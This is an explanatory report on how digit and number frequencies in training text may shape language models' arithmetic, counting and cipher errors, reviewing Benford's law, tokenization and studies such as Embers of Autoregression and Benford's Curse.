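# How number frequencies in training text shape language models' numerical errors

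## How a language model picks up the statistics of numbers in its training text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a corpus, the text its developers train it on. Every corpus contains some digits and numbers far more often than others. Models also make more errors with some numbers than with others. They get sums wrong, misjudge which of two numbers is larger, and return the same few numbers again and again when a user asks for a random one. Researchers disagree about whether the uneven frequencies in the corpus cause the uneven errors.

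Arithmetic makes a good test case because the right answer does not depend on frequency. The sum of 3 and 4 is 7 however rarely 7 appears in the corpus. An error on a task with exact rules, such as arithmetic, counting, comparing numbers or decoding a cipher, is a symbolic failure. Digit bias is a narrower pattern in which a model produces some digits more often than they appear in the correct answers. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) hypothesize that skewed digit frequencies in the corpus give the model a digit bias, which then causes wrong answers.

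### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a short group of digits. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, from the probability q that the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss for one token is −ln q, which is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.01. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss a little, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

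A toy corpus shows which predictions keep this penalty low. It consists of ten equations: 5−4=1, 9−8=1, 7−6=1, 1×1=1, 0+1=1, 1+1=2, 5−3=2, 8−6=2, 3+4=7 and 9−2=7. The answers are five 1s, three 2s and two 7s. A model that cannot use anything to the left of the equals sign has to give the same probabilities every time, and its average loss depends on those probabilities.

| Prediction after the equals sign | Average loss |
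|---|---|
| Equal probability for all ten digits | 2.30 |
| 90% for 1, 5% for 2, 5% for 7 | 1.55 |
| 50% for 1, 30% for 2, 20% for 7 (the raw frequencies) | 1.03 |
| 99% for the correct answer to each sum (requires the context) | 0.01 |

A model that makes the same prediction in every context gets the lowest average loss by matching each token's frequency in the corpus. If p is a token's share of the corpus and q is the probability the model gives it, slightly raising q lowers the average loss in proportion to p/q. Lowering q by the same amount for another token raises the loss in proportion to that token's p/q. Shifting probability between tokens can therefore reduce the loss until p/q is the same for every token. Since the shares and the probabilities each add up to one, that happens only when q equals p for every token.

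If a model can use the context, its best prediction after "3+4=" puts all the probability on 7, because that is always the answer in the corpus. It no longer matters that half of all answers are 1s. Leaning towards 1 would increase the model's loss, so training discourages it from relying on overall frequency wherever the context determines the answer.

Number frequencies can cause errors when a model has only weak evidence about the answer. They supply a prior, the probability a model gives an answer before taking the question into account. In the toy corpus, the prior favours 1 over 7 by five to two. Suppose a half-trained model's evidence from "3+4=" favours 7 over 1 by only two to one. Multiplying the odds gives five to four in favour of 1, so the model answers wrongly. Combining weak evidence with the prior is still the best approach for questions that resemble the corpus. On a test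 whose correct answers contain 1 and 7 equally often, however, it lowers accuracy and biases the errors towards 1.

Early in training, language models mostly reproduce raw token frequencies. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen tracked four language models through training and found that the predictions of all four approached these frequencies early on, then moved away as the models began to use other information. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022), Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues observed the same in translation models, whose early outputs matched the overall frequencies whatever sentence they were translating.

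Later training bears more directly on errors in finished models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They tested how well three simple measures account for the probability a model gives a word: the word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words. When the influence of word frequency peaks, the three measures together explain between 86% and 98% of the variation. The influence of word frequency then falls and that of sequence frequency rises, but word frequency continues to have an effect. Late in training, the models still over-predict common words relative to what the five-word sequences warrant, and small models do so more than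 large ones. The study tested English words in ordinary sentences, so it makes a lasting bias towards common digits plausible but does not demonstrate one.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found a matching order in how models learn to predict single tokens. They learn early to predict tokens that need only a short context, and learn last those that depend on more than 256 tokens of preceding text. A model can learn a digit's overall frequency without any context, but it needs every number in the calculation to answer a sum.

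### How numbers become tokens

Before training, developers choose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers split numbers in two main ways. Some cut every number into single digits, so 347 becomes the tokens 3, 4 and 7. Others keep groups of up to three digits together, so 347 is one token and a longer number is several.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, Phi-3 and Qwen models up to version 2.5 among those with single-digit tokens, and GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 among those with multi-digit tokens. OpenAI's open-weight GPT models also have a separate token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Both schemes remain in use. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026)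 reports that the recent Qwen3.8 splits numbers into single digits, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash groups up to three digits.

Whether a model's tokens hold one digit or several affects how it can do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with multi-digit tokens has to produce 578 in a single pass through the network, because the whole answer is one token. A model with single-digit tokens produces 5, then 7, then 8, so it can do part of the computation in the later passes.

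Tokenization also changes which counts from the training text could matter. Under single-digit tokenization, every numeral is made from the same ten tokens, none of which is rare. In the public text samples that Zhang and colleagues ran through the Qwen3.8 tokenizer, digits made up 4.7% of all tokens in English web pages and 14.9% in mathematical text. The digit 1 may appear more often than 9, but only particular sequences of digits are scarce. Under the three-digit scheme, which *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes for Llama 3, each number from 0 to 999 is a separate token with its own frequency, so a number such as 863 can be a rare token.

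### Inside the network

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network looks up a list of numerical values, 5,120 of them in the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. This list is the running state at that token's position, which researchers call the residual stream, and every layer adds to it.

Each layer makes its additions through two components. Attention moves information between positions: at the equals sign in "3+4=", attention can bring in what the network has computed at the 3, the plus sign and the 4. The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of units called feed-forward neurons. Its output is a sum,

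a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is a direction that training has fixed for one neuron and each a is that neuron's activation, which depends on the current running state. A neuron can therefore add its one direction strongly, weakly or not at all, but cannot change it. If the direction happens to favour the digit 1, the neuron pushes the prediction towards 1 whenever it is active, whether or not the sum calls for a 1. This makes it possible to test what a neuron does by pruning it, that is, by switching it off and seeing what changes.

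After the last layer, the network converts the running state into output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary (248,077 in Qwen3.8). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Adding to a token's score therefore multiplies its odds. In the toy corpus, the prior favours 1 over 7 by five to two, which corresponds to a gap of ln(5/2), about 0.92, between their scores. Evidence from the context has to outweigh that gap before 7 becomes more probable than 1.

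Meister and colleagues used this arithmetic to study where a network stores token frequencies. The final step of many networks includes a bias term, a constant added to each token's score regardless of context, which could hold the logarithm of each token's frequency exactly. But during ordinary training, the bias term hardly moved from its starting value. When the researchers set it to the log frequencies before training, translation quality was as good as before or better on five of six datasets, and the rest of the network no longer gave common tokens higher probabilities than rare ones. An ordinary model therefore stores frequency information somewhere in its other weights, and anyone who suspects that this information causes errors must first locate it there.

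### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has been through pretraining only. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training is all the training after that, including instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The chat assistants that most people use are post-trained.

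A chat assistant's preference for certain numbers could come from pretraining or from instruction tuning. Comparing a base model with its tuned version helps to separate the two. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick a number from a range such as 1 to 30, found that instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers but base models do not. Counting round numbers in the pretraining corpus would not have revealed this change.

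Developers of leading models rarely publish their corpora, so it is often impossible to count how often numbers appear in them. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate what Qwen3.8 trained on from public text and six guesses at the mixture. Exact counts are available for models with open corpora, such as Pythia and OLMo, which is one reason much of the evidence about number frequencies comes from small or older models.

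### How often numbers occur in text

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of logarithm tables, those for numbers beginning with 1, showed more wear than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford found the same preference for low first digits in a range of datasets in 1938, and the pattern now bears his name. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

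P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The formula measures distances on a logarithmic scale, where 1 to 2 covers 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10 and 9 to 10 covers only 4.6%. Quantities that spread evenly over several powers of ten on this scale, as town populations roughly do, follow the law well, but quantities confined to a narrow range, such as adult heights, do not.

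Benford's law concerns first digits. Second digits are distributed almost evenly, from 12.0% for 0 down to 8.5% for 9, so a count of all the digits in a text will show a weaker skew than the table unless most of the numbers are short. They usually are, and Shao and colleagues found a skew towards small digits in the training corpus of OLMo 2.

Larger whole numbers appear less often in text. Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, found this decline in seven languages, with local peaks at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, measured how often the number words from 1 to 99 appear in digitised books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n², so a number ten times as large appeared about a hundredth as often, and the frequency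 profiles of any two languages correlated at 0.97 or more. They also found smaller peaks at numbers with many small factors. For example, 24 is more common than 26, and 36 more common than 34, in all six languages.

*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed counts for English, based on 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words from the late twentieth century. The number 1 accounts for 18.1% of all whole numbers in the corpus, 2 for 10.8% and 3 for 5.9%. Round numbers are far more common than their neighbours. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, against 881 for 99 and 429 for 101, and 1,000 occurs 6,975 times, against 182 for 999 and 54 for 1,001. Numerals between 1,000 and 2,000 are unusually common for their size because many of them are years, and their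 frequency rises towards 1994, when the compilers finished collecting texts.

The peak for the current year is even higher on the web. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira queried a search engine in December 2004 for the numbers up to 100,000 for their paper *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*. The number 2004 appeared on about 3 billion of the 8 billion indexed pages, while 1,000 appeared on 154 million.

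These counts also show that Benford's law only roughly describes the numbers in text. The law holds exactly if the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n. Dorogovtsev and colleagues tested this and found that the frequency of powers of ten fell much more slowly, roughly as 1/n^0.5, while that of numbers not ending in zero fell faster, as 1/n^1.3. The regression that Woodin and colleagues fitted to numbers up to a million implies an exponent of about 1.6 after allowing for roundness, and the exponent from books is 2. The exponents differ partly because the teams counted different things. A web page that repeats a number twenty times adds one to a count of pages and twenty to a count of occurrences. If two-digit numbers followed 1/n² with no peaks, about 57% of them would start with 1, nearly twice the share under Benford's law.

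Two further details make it harder to link such counts to a model. Woodin and colleagues found that written English mostly spells out the numbers from 1 to 9, so a count of numerals misses much of what a corpus contains about small quantities. "Three" and "3" are also different tokens. In addition, a single source can distort the totals. Woodin and colleagues traced an odd surplus of numbers between 36,000 and 40,000 in the British National Corpus to page references in one news archive.

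*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the numbers in language models' training text as mostly small integers, round numbers and common dates, with few long operands. Fu and colleagues found that the frequencies of number tokens peak at every second, fifth and tenth number.

### From the corpus to an error

Number frequencies in the training text cause errors only if three things happen. The model's weights must encode the frequencies. The encoded frequencies must then shift the model's outputs, for instance by raising the score of the digit 1. Finally, the shifted outputs must turn answers that would have been right into wrong ones. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a network may store digit frequencies but override them whenever the context is clear, or it may over-produce 1s only in answers that it would have got wrong anyway.

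A correlation between a corpus statistic and a model's errors, such as a finding that models make more errors on numbers that are rarer in the corpus, does not test any of the steps that might connect the two. The usual problem is a confound, a third factor that affects both, and the size of the numbers is an obvious candidate. Small numbers are common in text and also easy to calculate with (2 × 3 takes one step, while 47 × 83 takes several), so even a model insensitive to frequency would make more errors on the rarer numbers.

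Each link requires its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test whether the corpus shapes the weights by retraining a model on deliberately altered text and comparing it with the original. They can test whether particular weights shift the outputs through interventions such as pruning. To connect the outputs to errors, they have to show that removing the preference corrects wrong answers, not just that it makes the favoured digit less frequent. Shao and colleagues report a strong correlation between corpus and behaviour, and write that establishing causality would require controlled interventions during training.

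Language models' numerical errors and number preferences have four possible explanations. The first is that common digits and answers become defaults, which the model produces when its calculation does not settle the answer. The second is that models learn rare numbers less well because the training data contains fewer examples of them. The third is that the errors come from how the model calculates and how its tokenizer splits numbers, with frequency playing little or no role. The fourth is that the preferences come from post-training rather than from the pretraining corpus.

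## The view that common digits and answers become the model's defaults

When a language model cannot work out an answer, it usually gives one anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. This argument explains why models guess, but not why a model guesses 1 rather than 9. According to the view that common digits and answers become defaults, the model guesses whatever was common in its training text.

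In the strongest version of this view, frequency makes no difference when the model can work out the answer from the question. A model can get most sums right and still lean towards 1s when its calculation fails. The view also predicts which mistakes a model makes, as well as how many. Wrong answers should be more common in text than the right answers they replace, so a model should write 1 in place of 9 more often than 9 in place of 1. These mistakes should become more frequent as tasks get harder. When the right answer is a common one, the default should make the model more accurate.

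### Weighing the prior against the evidence

Bayes' rule gives this idea an exact form:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(answer) × P(question | answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question. On the right, P(answer) is the prior and P(question | answer) is the evidence, which measures how well the answer fits the question. We can compare two answers by multiplying the odds, as in the toy corpus.

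Suppose a model has to write the first digit of 31 × 32. The product, 992, is so close to 1,000 that a small error in a rough estimate can change the first digit from 9 to 1. Say the model's partial calculation favours 9 over 1 by four to one. Under Benford's law, 1 is about 6.6 times as common as 9 as a first digit. Combining the two gives odds of 6.6 to 4 in favour of 1, or a 62% probability. The model will favour 1 whenever its evidence for 9 is weaker than 6.6 to 1.

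| Evidence for 9 over 1 | Probability of 9 if both digits are equally common | Probability of 9 under Benford's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 13% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 38% |
| 6.6 to 1 | 87% | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 94% |

How often the wrong digit appears also depends on how the software picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model writes 1 every time when the evidence is 4 to 1 and never when it is 20 to 1. If the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model writes 1 in 62% of attempts in the first case and 25% in the second.

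The figure of 6.6 applies only to first digits. Among second digits, 1 is just 1.3 times as common as 9. A model that had learned how often each digit occurs at each position would therefore strongly favour 1 at the start of a number but hardly favour it after that.

### Predictions from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based this view on how language models are trained. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they argued that the problem a system was shaped to solve helps predict where it will fail, much as biologists trace human back pain to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Since language models learn by predicting text, McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of a piece of text to affect a model's performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

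McCoy and colleagues argued that a prior can affect a model's answers even in a task with exact rules. In principle it should have no effect, because only one answer is consistent with the question. The evidence for every other answer is zero, and zero multiplied by any prior is still zero. In their account, however, a neural network rarely estimates the evidence so precisely. It leaves some probability on several wrong answers, and the prior then helps determine which answer it gives. They claimed that a network should behave like a system that multiplies a prior by the evidence, not that it performs this calculation.

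They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, better when the correct answer is probable text, and somewhat better when the input is probable text. They tested these predictions on eleven tasks with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly asking for an answer without intermediate steps. Both models are long out of date, so the results are better evidence of the kind of error the view predicts than of how often current models make it.

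#### Ciphers

The clearest results came from a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some of the words for unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of that set to make a third. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the letters spell, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and only 13% of the shuffled ones.

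The wrong answers support the view more directly than the accuracy figures do. In another test, the researchers replaced one word in each likely sentence with a similar but implausible one. For example, they changed "their own" to "their owl" at the end of a sentence about people building a bridge, and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one.

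With rot-10, a rarely used cipher, GPT-4's answers often had almost nothing to do with the input. For example, it returned a popular motivational saying, a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox, and the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. On average, correcting a rot-10 answer took 68.4 single-letter edits, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. This fits the Bayesian account, which predicts that a model relies more on its prior when the evidence is weaker, as it is for a task the model has barely learned.

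The rot-13 cipher also helps separate a preference for common answers from difficulty with rare inputs. It shifts each letter by 13 places, half the alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. But decoding turns improbable text into probable text, and encoding does the reverse. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but encoded only 21% of them, so the output's probability seems to matter more than the input's.

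#### Counting

The counting test is closer to the numerical errors this report covers. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, with 30 lists of each length, and asked how many items each contained. They then compared accuracy with how often each number appears in a billion words of C4, a public collection of web text. Larger numbers are rarer but also take longer to count to, so they compared accuracy with size too. The rank correlation between accuracy and frequency ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the two models and two kinds of list. Accuracy also fell with size, but that correlation was weaker in all four cases, at 0.57 to 0.81.

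To control for size, the researchers chose numbers at least twice as frequent as any of their four nearest neighbours. Both models were much more accurate on these numbers than on the neighbours, whose average size is the same. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29.

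The default may explain the 97% accuracy on lists of 30 as much as it explains the 17% accuracy on lists of 29. A model that answered 30 for every list of roughly that length would get all the lists of 30 right and all the lists of 29 wrong, without counting. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 29 letters. However, numbers much more frequent than their neighbours tend to be round, and people also round when they estimate, so the test cannot distinguish a default to frequent numbers from a learned habit of giving round estimates.

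#### Arithmetic

The arithmetic results support this view less than they first appear to. GPT-4 correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32 in 33% of cases, but it never correctly multiplied by 7/5 and added 31. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common in text, while the second has no special use. McCoy and colleagues then chose inputs that gave both calculations the same set of correct answers, and GPT-4 scored 44% on the first and 0% on the second. Because the answers were the same, their frequency cannot explain the difference. The experiment shows that a familiar procedure helps, which could be true even if the model had no preference among digits.

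One of the errors also does not fit the view that the model simply defaults to the common procedure. Asked to apply the unfamiliar calculation to 328, GPT-4 gave 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2, and the more common Fahrenheit conversion would have given 622.4.

### Too many 1s on a balanced test

Shao and colleagues looked for defaults among individual digits. They found that dig frequencies in OLMo 2's 22.4-terabyte corpus were skewed in a way that closely matched Benford's law. They built a benchmark of seven tasks: adding or subtracting, multiplying, dividing, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence. Each task has more than 1,000 questions, and the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. A model without digit bias should therefore produce each digit about 10% of the time.

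All six models that Shao and colleagues tested produced too many small digits. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits on a task, while 8 and 9 were scarce. The table shows the exact share of 1s for four of the models on four tasks, with the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in brackets. Shao and colleagues reported these shares as a baseline for a later experiment in which they switched off neurons.

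| Model | Evaluate a function | Solve an equation | Find a root | Continue a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.3% (12%) | 16.2% (3%) | 11.9% (0.1%) | 11.7% (4%) |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% (27%) | 14.5% (8%) | 21.6% (1%) | 11.9% (13%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5% (38%) | 15.9% (34%) | 16.3% (20%) | 14.1% (15%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7% (60%) | 11.0% (89%) | 17.5% (13%) | 11.4% (40%) |

Every share is above 10%, as the view predicts. The results only partly support the prediction that the excess grows as accuracy falls. Gemma 2 fits it, with a share of 1s that rose from 11.0% on equations, which it usually got right, to 17.5% on roots, which it usually got wrong. But Llama 2 got almost every root wrong, and its share of 1s was only 11.9%. On sequences, all four models were wrong more than half the time, yet the share stayed below 12% for three of them. One possible reason is that a sequence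 question contains many digits that a model can copy into a wrong answer, so it falls back on a default less often.

These comparisons between tasks depend on how evenly the benchmark spreads its digits. The body of the paper calls the answer sets collectively balanced, while the revised abstract of November 2025 calls the digits uniform within each task. If the digits were balanced only across the whole benchmark, some of the variation between tasks could come from the questions rather than the model.

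An excess of 1s would also not establish that a preference for 1 causes errors. Correct answers contain exactly the right digits, so the whole excess must come from wrong answers. The preference may have made those answers wrong, or the calculation may have failed for some other reason and the model then produced common digits.

#### The first wrong digit

To find where each error began, Shao and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the correct one from left to right and recorded the first wrong digit. If the correct answer is 5856 and the model writes 5186, that digit is 1. Later digits are less informative because the model is continuing a number that is already wrong. In Mistral 7B, the first wrong digits were even more skewed towards small values than its answers as a whole, and they closely followed Benford's law.

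This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers, while the benchmark balances digits across all positions. Small first digits can still be more common in a test balanced this way. For example, the answers 19, 28, 37, 46 and 50 contain each of the ten digits exactly once, yet none of them starts with a digit above 5. On such a test, a model that guessed a small first digit would be more likely to be right.

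Shao and colleagues combine the first wrong digits from all positions, so their results have two possible explanations. If most of the errors occurred at the start of a number, a skew like Benford's law could be a sensible guess about how answers begin. If most occurred at later digits, where Benford's law predicts a nearly even spread, a strong skew would mean that the model was wrongly applying the frequencies of first digits to later ones. Separate results for each position, and an answer key balanced at each position, would show which explanation is right.

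#### Whose corpus?

The digit counts and the first wrong digits also come from different models. Shao and colleagues left OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 out of the first-error analysis because those models use multi-digit tokens. As a result, there is no first-error result for OLMo 2, which has a published corpus and shows an excess of small digits. The analysis did include Mistral 7B, but its developer has not published the training corpus.

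Mistral's corpus very probably favours small digits too. Pajot and colleagues found nearly identical number frequencies in books in six languages, and most large corpora draw on the same web. If every corpus has this skew, the comparison includes no model trained on text without it, so anything else the six models share could explain the excess of 1s equally well.

#### Repeating a number from the question

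In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which required almost no calculation, Shao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list and checked whether it had identified that number correctly. The model was right much more often when the digit it had to produce was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. In one case the list ended in 1.81 and 8.26, and the model named 1.81 as the last number.

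Since the right answer appears in the question, differences in calculation difficulty cannot explain the gap. The error also fits the Bayesian account, because the model had two candidates, with evidence that should have favoured 8.26 and a prior that favoured the number starting with 1. The model may have been using a different prior, however, such as one about which numbers people tend to double in worked examples.

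### Why overall frequencies would matter at all

An ideal predictor would make little use of digit frequencies across a whole corpus. If it could not predict the answer to 31 × 32 with confidence, it would fall back on the answers to similar multiplications, not on the digits in recipes, dates and page numbers. In the toy corpus of ten equations, the digit 1 makes up a third of all digits but half of the answers, and 9 appears twice but never as an answer. A model would therefore sometimes write 9 after an equals sign if its default were based on all digits, but never if it were based on answers.

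Anyone who holds this view therefore has to explain why frequencies from the whole corpus affect a prediction when better statistics are available. One explanation is that these frequencies are easy to learn and the network never fully unlearns them. Michaelov and colleagues observed that word frequency has a lasting influence, which fits this explanation. They suggest that this influence is stronger in smaller models because these have less capacity for anything more complex. The models in Shao and colleagues' study are small by current standards, so this explanation would fit them better than it fits leading models.

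In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how far the predictions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model lay from the token frequencies in its training corpus. The less confident the prediction, the closer it was to those frequencies. They also found neurons in the last layer that raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons can move a prediction towards the corpus frequencies or away from them.

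The link between uncertainty and frequency is not by itself evidence of a flaw in the model, because an ideal predictor would also end up close to the overall frequencies when the context contains little information. Stronger evidence comes from one of the neurons, which brought predictions closer to the corpus frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. The view that common digits become defaults depends on this kind of bias toward common tokens, but their measurements covered the whole vocabulary and did not single out digits.

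Defaults on unfamiliar questions may reflect a general tendency of neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's outputs often converge on a constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which in the toy corpus was the raw frequencies of the answers. Most sums with long operands are unfamiliar in this sense because few of them appear in any corpus.

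It is still unclear which frequencies determine the default. The prompt influenced some of GPT-4's cipher errors. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode a sentence beginning "This decision", it wrote "This decryption". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", but it suits a request about ciphers. A prompt about arithmetic could similarly shift a model's default towards numbers common in arithmetic.

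The default may also come from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) examined what happens when some of those examples ask about things the model did not learn in its earlier training. The model can still lower its loss on them by learning a "blind guess", the response that fits such examples best on average. On new unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned models' answers moved towards the responses in those examples. A few thousand worked solutions could create a preference for 1 in this way.

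## The view that rare numbers are simply learned less well

Number frequencies could also cause errors earlier, when the model processes the question. If the corpus contains few examples of a number, the model may learn a poor representation of its value and will then get sums containing that number wrong. On this view, accuracy depends on the frequency of the operands, the numbers that go into the calculation. The errors need not lean towards common answers.

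If a model represents 23 so imprecisely that it often confuses 23 with neighbouring numbers, it may answer 23 × 18 with 432 (24 × 18) or 396 (22 × 18) instead of 414. Neither mistake requires a preference for common digits. Questions that share an answer could distinguish this view from the view that common answers become defaults. Both 24 × 18 and 16 × 27 equal 432, so a default towards 432 would help equally with both. If the model has learned rare numbers less well, it should do worse on the pair with the rarer operands.

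The two effects can also combine. When a model represents an operand poorly, it has only weak evidence about the answer, so the prior influences its output more. A bias towards common answers therefore does not rule out poor learning of rare numbers.

The mechanism depends on the tokenizer. Training adjusts a token's embedding, the list of values that represents it in the network, mainly when the token appears in the text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* argues that rare numerical forms therefore have noisy embeddings, and that the model has too few examples to learn which number each form stands for. In a model with single-digit tokens, which are all common, the problem would have to lie in the later layers, which are trained on fewer examples of combining 8, 6 and 3 into a number than of combining 1, 0 and 0.

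An experiment with verbs shows that one model can have both problems. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, chose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. In grammatical but meaningless sentences, BERT chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the other, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. The researchers then retrained BERT on text with altered verb frequencies and found that a verb form's own frequency and its frequency relative to the alternative both affected BERT's choices. BERT made errors with rare verbs because it had not learned whether the form was singular or plural. That did not explain its errors when the wrong form was much more common, which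 look more like a default to the common form.

### The performance gap

The best-known evidence for this view in arithmetic comes from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in it. They also counted co-occurrences, cases where two or three terms appeared within five words of each other.

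Two of the eleven tasks were ordinary multiplication and addition, with a first operand below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Two more replaced the name of the operation with a # sign, so the model had to infer the operation from worked examples in the prompt. The other seven were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes. Each prompt contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 worked examples.

For each task, Razeghi and colleagues calculated a performance gap:

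gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

A "term" can be the first operand, both operands, or the first operand and the correct answer. The arithmetic tasks had about 100 first operands, so the gap for first operands is the difference in accuracy between about ten common numbers and about ten rarer ones. The table gives GPT-J's results, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

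| Task | Worked examples | Accuracy | Gap: first operand | Gap: both operands | Gap: operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication with # | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
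| Multiplication with # | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition with # | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition with # | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

Given two worked examples, GPT-J answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common first operands than for the rarest, so it must have answered at least 77.6% of questions correctly for the most common and at most 22.4% for the rarest. GPT-J was also more than 20 points more accurate with 24 as the first operand than with 23.

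A small gap is harder to interpret, because a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong cannot have a large one. Razeghi and colleagues found that the gap usually grew as they added worked examples, and took this as a further sign that the model was relying on patterns in its training text. Some of the growth may reflect higher accuracy. In multiplication with the # sign and two examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 3.1%, so the gap could not have exceeded 31 points even if every correct answer had involved the most common tenth of operands. With 16 examples, accuracy was 11.0% and that limit no longer applied.

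#### Decades to years

When GPT-J converted decades to years, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers disappeared as the prompt included more worked examples. With two examples, accuracy was 76.5%, and numbers that often appeared with the word "decade" in the training text had a 38.8-point advantage over those that rarely did. With four examples, accuracy rose to 96.7% and the gap fell to 2.9 points. With eight, accuracy was 99.6% and the gap was zero.

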